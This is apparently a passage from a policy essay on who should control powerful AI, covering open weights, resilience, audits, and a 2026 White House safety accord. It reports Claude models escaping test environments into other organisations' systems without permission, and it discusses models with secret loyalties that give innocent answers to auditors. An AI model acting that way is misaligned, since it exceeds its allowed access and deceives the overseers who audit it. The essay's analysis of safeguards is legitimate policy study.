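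*All Watched Over* (Barak, 2026) argues more broadly against putting anybody in charge. Boaz Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI safety at OpenAI. He writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he counts AI itself as a party. He thinks an AI that looked after people as a parent looks after children would be close to a benevolent dictator. He accepts that developers should train guardrails into their models, but he doesn't think a model's good character can replace democracy.

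Barak compares today's AI with the computers of the 1960s, which were large, expensive and often associated with the military. Hobbyists who wanted computers to give ordinary people more freedom helped create the personal computer. He admits that AI is moving in the opposite direction, because better models need bigger data centres, but he thinks laws and institutions can still determine who gets to use them. He also warns that governments have used real dangers to justify taking away people's freedom, as in the McCarthy period, when there really were Soviet spies in the United States.

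He proposes few practical measures, so his essay is more useful as a statement of goals than as a plan. The comparison with personal computers is also limited, because nobody in 1977 worried that a home computer could design a weapon.

### Open weights and resilience

Publishing a model's weights is the most thorough way to spread access to it. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, change it, or train it to stop refusing requests, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. In June 2026, one government order to Anthropic was enough to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. The order would have had little effect if thousands of people had already downloaded the models' weights.

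Open weights therefore protect people from being cut off by a company or government. They offer less protection against an opponent with far more hardware. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* makes the general objection to Buterin that a large group can build everything a small group can, and more. Households can use solar panels, but only a large group can manufacture them. Similarly, somebody with a downloaded model might run one or two copies, while a company with a million chips could run a million.

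In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against trying to stop capable AI from spreading. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to delay the spread for longer would have to restrict open weights and license new models, and might end up deciding what AI research people could publish.

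They compare this with encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they had already proposed in *AI as Normal Technology*. Hospitals, schools and power companies would get help using AI to find weaknesses in their software. Companies that make DNA to order would screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and trusted experts would look for gaps in the controls by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would help whether an attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all.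 RAND, an American research organisation, expects the ability to recover to matter more as AI failures grow more severe and spread more easily between systems.

Resilience is also hard to organise, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. An order to block a model may need only one official's signature, while protecting thousands of hospitals requires funding from legislators and cooperation between agencies that often work badly together. The hospitals least able to defend themselves may be the last to get help.

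*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, takes a position between the two sides. Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, agrees that restrictions can't hold for long, but says their opponents often don't explain how to prevent catastrophic misuse. Defenders could prepare during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between the best models gaining a dangerous ability and everyone else getting it. It often takes a couple of years before an AI capability that once needed a huge computing cluster can run on a good laptop.

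Developers could also decide how openly to release each model individually. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing this decision on a rigorous assessment of the model's risks, but found no commonly adopted standard for doing so. Somebody would have to set the standard and check the assessments, so this approach still needs a controller, though perhaps a fairly weak one.

### How many people could safely have it

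Wide access worries people because the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of holders of very powerful AI. If each holder has a 0.1% chance each year of trying to cause a catastrophe with it, and every attempt succeeds because there are no defences, the yearly risk is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with 1,000.

| Holders | No defences | Defences stop 90% of attempts | Defences stop 99% | Defences stop 99.9% |
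|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% | 10% |

Defences that stop 99% of attempts bring the risk from 1,000 holders back to about 1%. With 100,000 holders, defences would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to achieve the same.

The calculation treats all holders alike, but a hospital is much less likely to attack anyone than a terrorist group. A developer can try to exclude terrorists if it sells access, but not if it publishes the weights. But most holders would be potential defenders. If increasing the number of holders from ten to 1,000 improved defences enough to stop 99% of attempts, the extra access wouldn't increase the risk. So the dispute depends mainly on whether defence can keep up with attack.

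The risk also depends on when people get access. Suppose AI makes a new kind of attack possible and defenders need six months to learn to stop it. The risk of an attack over those six months is about 39% if 1,000 people have the AI from the start, but about 0.5% if only ten have it until the defences are ready. This supports using Toner's buffer, though it justifies a short delay much better than a permanent restriction.

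The optimist in an August 2026 debate about rule by a single person, who thought secure power might improve a ruler, doubts that defence can keep up with attack. The optimist accepts that today's open-weight models probably make the world safer. But future AI might be able to improve itself and invent new weapons, and the optimist compares it to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. An attacker would need only one weapon that defenders couldn't counter. As equipment became smaller and cheaper, governments would have to watch more places to find secret weapons factories or data centres. This would lead to near-total surveillance, and whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that wide access was meant to avoid.

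This is a serious problem for anyone who expects wide access to remain safe indefinitely. But keeping AI in a few hands would probably require much the same surveillance, because those few would have to find everyone who tried to build their own. As a possible solution, the optimist mentions using encryption to let several parties share control of the monitoring without any of them seeing private information they could abuse. Nobody has shown that this would work on the necessary scale.

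The evidence on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage is mixed, and the best of it comes from computer security. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have for years been far better than people at some of this work, and anybody could download them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders benefited more, partly because they had better access to their own systems. They also admit that defenders struggled for a while on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

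Accidents at AI companies are less reassuring. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Those systems failed to keep the models out even though nobody had intended an attack.

Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but air filters and vaccines take time to manufacture. However, a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all of these harder to get. Past success in defending software is therefore weak evidence of whether a society could survive wide access to AI that helps people make viruses.

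### Safeguards against both people and AI

Many arrangements are possible between a single controller and open access for everyone. In its report on coups, Forethought recommends several safeguards that would let people inside and outside an AI project stop one another from misusing it. Most would also help catch an AI with goals of its own.

Independent audits could check a model for secret loyalties. A model trained well to hide a loyalty will give innocent answers, so auditors would need to examine the inside of the model and its training data, and ideally the training code and the record of who changed it. The company can weaken an audit by choosing a lenient auditor or limiting what the auditor sees. If a company won't give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests that an internal team do the deeper audit, though that team might report to the executive who planted the loyalty.

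A company's security rules are usually meant to stop outsiders, but they have to apply to the chief executive too in order to protect everyone else from the company's leaders. The company could require several people to approve any use of a model without guardrails, and give different teams control of different stages of training. It could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places. If a person or an AI later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. But this check can't detect a loyalty that somebody inserted before the fingerprint was made, and a chief executive could dismiss security staff who refused to cooperate. Researchers also routinely retrain models, which gives them many chances to remove the guardrails.

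Companies could disclose what their best models can do, who is using them and how much computing power each use takes. Disclosure matters most for unreleased models, since outsiders may not know they exist. Forethought proposes that companies share sensitive details with a significant number of employees, legislators from every major party and independent experts, and publish the rest. But a company can hide information from all of them, and a government can classify it, as the Trump administration's secret rules for releasing models suggest.

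Some decisions could require approval from several parties. For example, a contract might let either the government or its supplier veto an especially dangerous use of AI. Forethought considers such contracts promising because they are fairly easy to introduce, but a government can easily retaliate against the supplier. Anthropic's two limits on military use worked much like a partial veto, and the Department of War responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

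Buying an army's AI from several suppliers limits the damage if one company has made its systems secretly loyal, but not if the systems are openly loyal to a president. If Davidson is right that a plotter might need only a tenth of an army's AI, the other suppliers' systems would have to intervene in a crisis. The government can end the arrangement by merging its suppliers or blacklisting some of them.

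Sharing access prevents one group from being the only one with the strongest AI. Forethought would vary access according to what the AI can do. It would usually make AI that helps with political strategy widely available, and give hacking tools first to the people who protect important systems. Employees and auditors would get AI that does AI research, so that they could recognise a sophisticated secret loyalty. Only government would have access to military AI, and several public bodies would oversee it. The developer could withdraw access at any time, and a government could order it to, unless the model's weights were already public.

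Employees who report abuses need a secure channel and protection from retaliation. Legislators can repeal that protection, but automation may be a bigger threat to whistleblowing because it leaves fewer people who could report an abuse. If 200 employees knew about an abuse and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that somebody did. If automation left only five employees, the chance would be 5%. Forethought suggests that AI systems could report requests for help with a coup, though whoever trains the systems could remove this feature.

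### When one risk falls and another rises

All seven safeguards make it harder for a person to seize power with AI, but some of them make other dangers worse.

| Safeguard | Danger from the AI's own goals | Danger of misuse by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Lower | Slightly higher, if auditors leak secrets |
| Security that binds executives | Lower | Lower |
| Disclosure of capabilities | Lower | Higher, if the details help attackers |
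| Approval by several parties | Lower | Probably lower |
| Several suppliers | Uncertain | Higher, with more places to steal models from |
| Shared access | Uncertain | Higher |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Lower | Slightly higher, if they reveal dangerous details |

Several developers could check one another's AI, but each additional developer might also cut corners and lose control of its own. Similarly, giving more people access to a model makes it more likely that someone will notice it misbehaving, but also that someone will run it carelessly.

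Suppose a single holder has a 3% chance each year of using AI to seize power. The chance falls to 0.5% with ten holders who can check one another, and to 0.1% with 1,000. Adding the earlier figures for misuse without defences brings the total risk to about 3.1% with one holder, 1.5% with ten and 63% with 1,000. With defences that stop 99% of misuse, the total for 1,000 holders would fall to about 1.1%, which is lower than for one holder but higher than the 0.5% for ten. These numbers are invented, but they show how sharing a dangerous ability among a few independent groups could be safer than either extreme. Having no holders would be safest, if nobody could get around the guardrails and become the only holder.

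An AI that reports its operator could expose a coup, but it would have to act against the person giving it orders, and it might misunderstand what that person is doing. Forethought's proposal limits this danger because the AI would only alert independent people, who would then decide what to do. Law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders, raises a milder version of the same problem.

Security that binds executives has the fewest drawbacks, apart from slowing research. It could also be one of the hardest measures to introduce, because the executives would have to agree to restrict themselves. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but hopes that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity will never seriously consider trying.

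### What companies and governments have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino explains that each company should monitor its models during training and use for risks including hacking and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the results and make sure any problems get fixed.

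The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and a fuller account by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, give these dates:

| Date | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
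| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord is voluntary, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it was only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

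It also covers only part of the industry. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, Google and Meta signed, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not. No Chinese developer signed either.

The published terms don't directly address a power grab. The controls cover dangerous abilities and models that behave in unintended ways. An auditor might treat a secret loyalty as a problem with a model's alignment, but a model that openly obeyed a chief executive could pass every check. The board committee could object to that if it were truly independent, but Altman's quick return to OpenAI suggests independence may not be enough.

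Some auditors have complained that nobody sets rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole, and an auditor makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both work for audit firms, which could gain from rules that excluded cheaper competitors. Their complaint is still reasonable, because a company that pays its auditor can look for one that asks few questions. Congress created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies in 2002, after Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron.

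The US government tests some models itself too. It signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration has also taken a step towards resilience. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that, in the June executive order, Trump told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearing house that would work with industry to find and fix software flaws. Companies would join voluntarily, and the clearing house couldn't force organisations such as hospitals to install the fixes.

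Some states have passed laws that bind developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also protects some employees who warn about those risks. But the law defines a catastrophe mainly by the number of people hurt or the cost of the damage, so it might not protect somebody who reported a quiet plan to take over a government.

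The accord has no legal force, but if a company ignored it by failing to hire an auditor, the Trump administration could still apply the kind of pressure it applied to Anthropic. It could do the same to a company whose chief executive had criticised the president.
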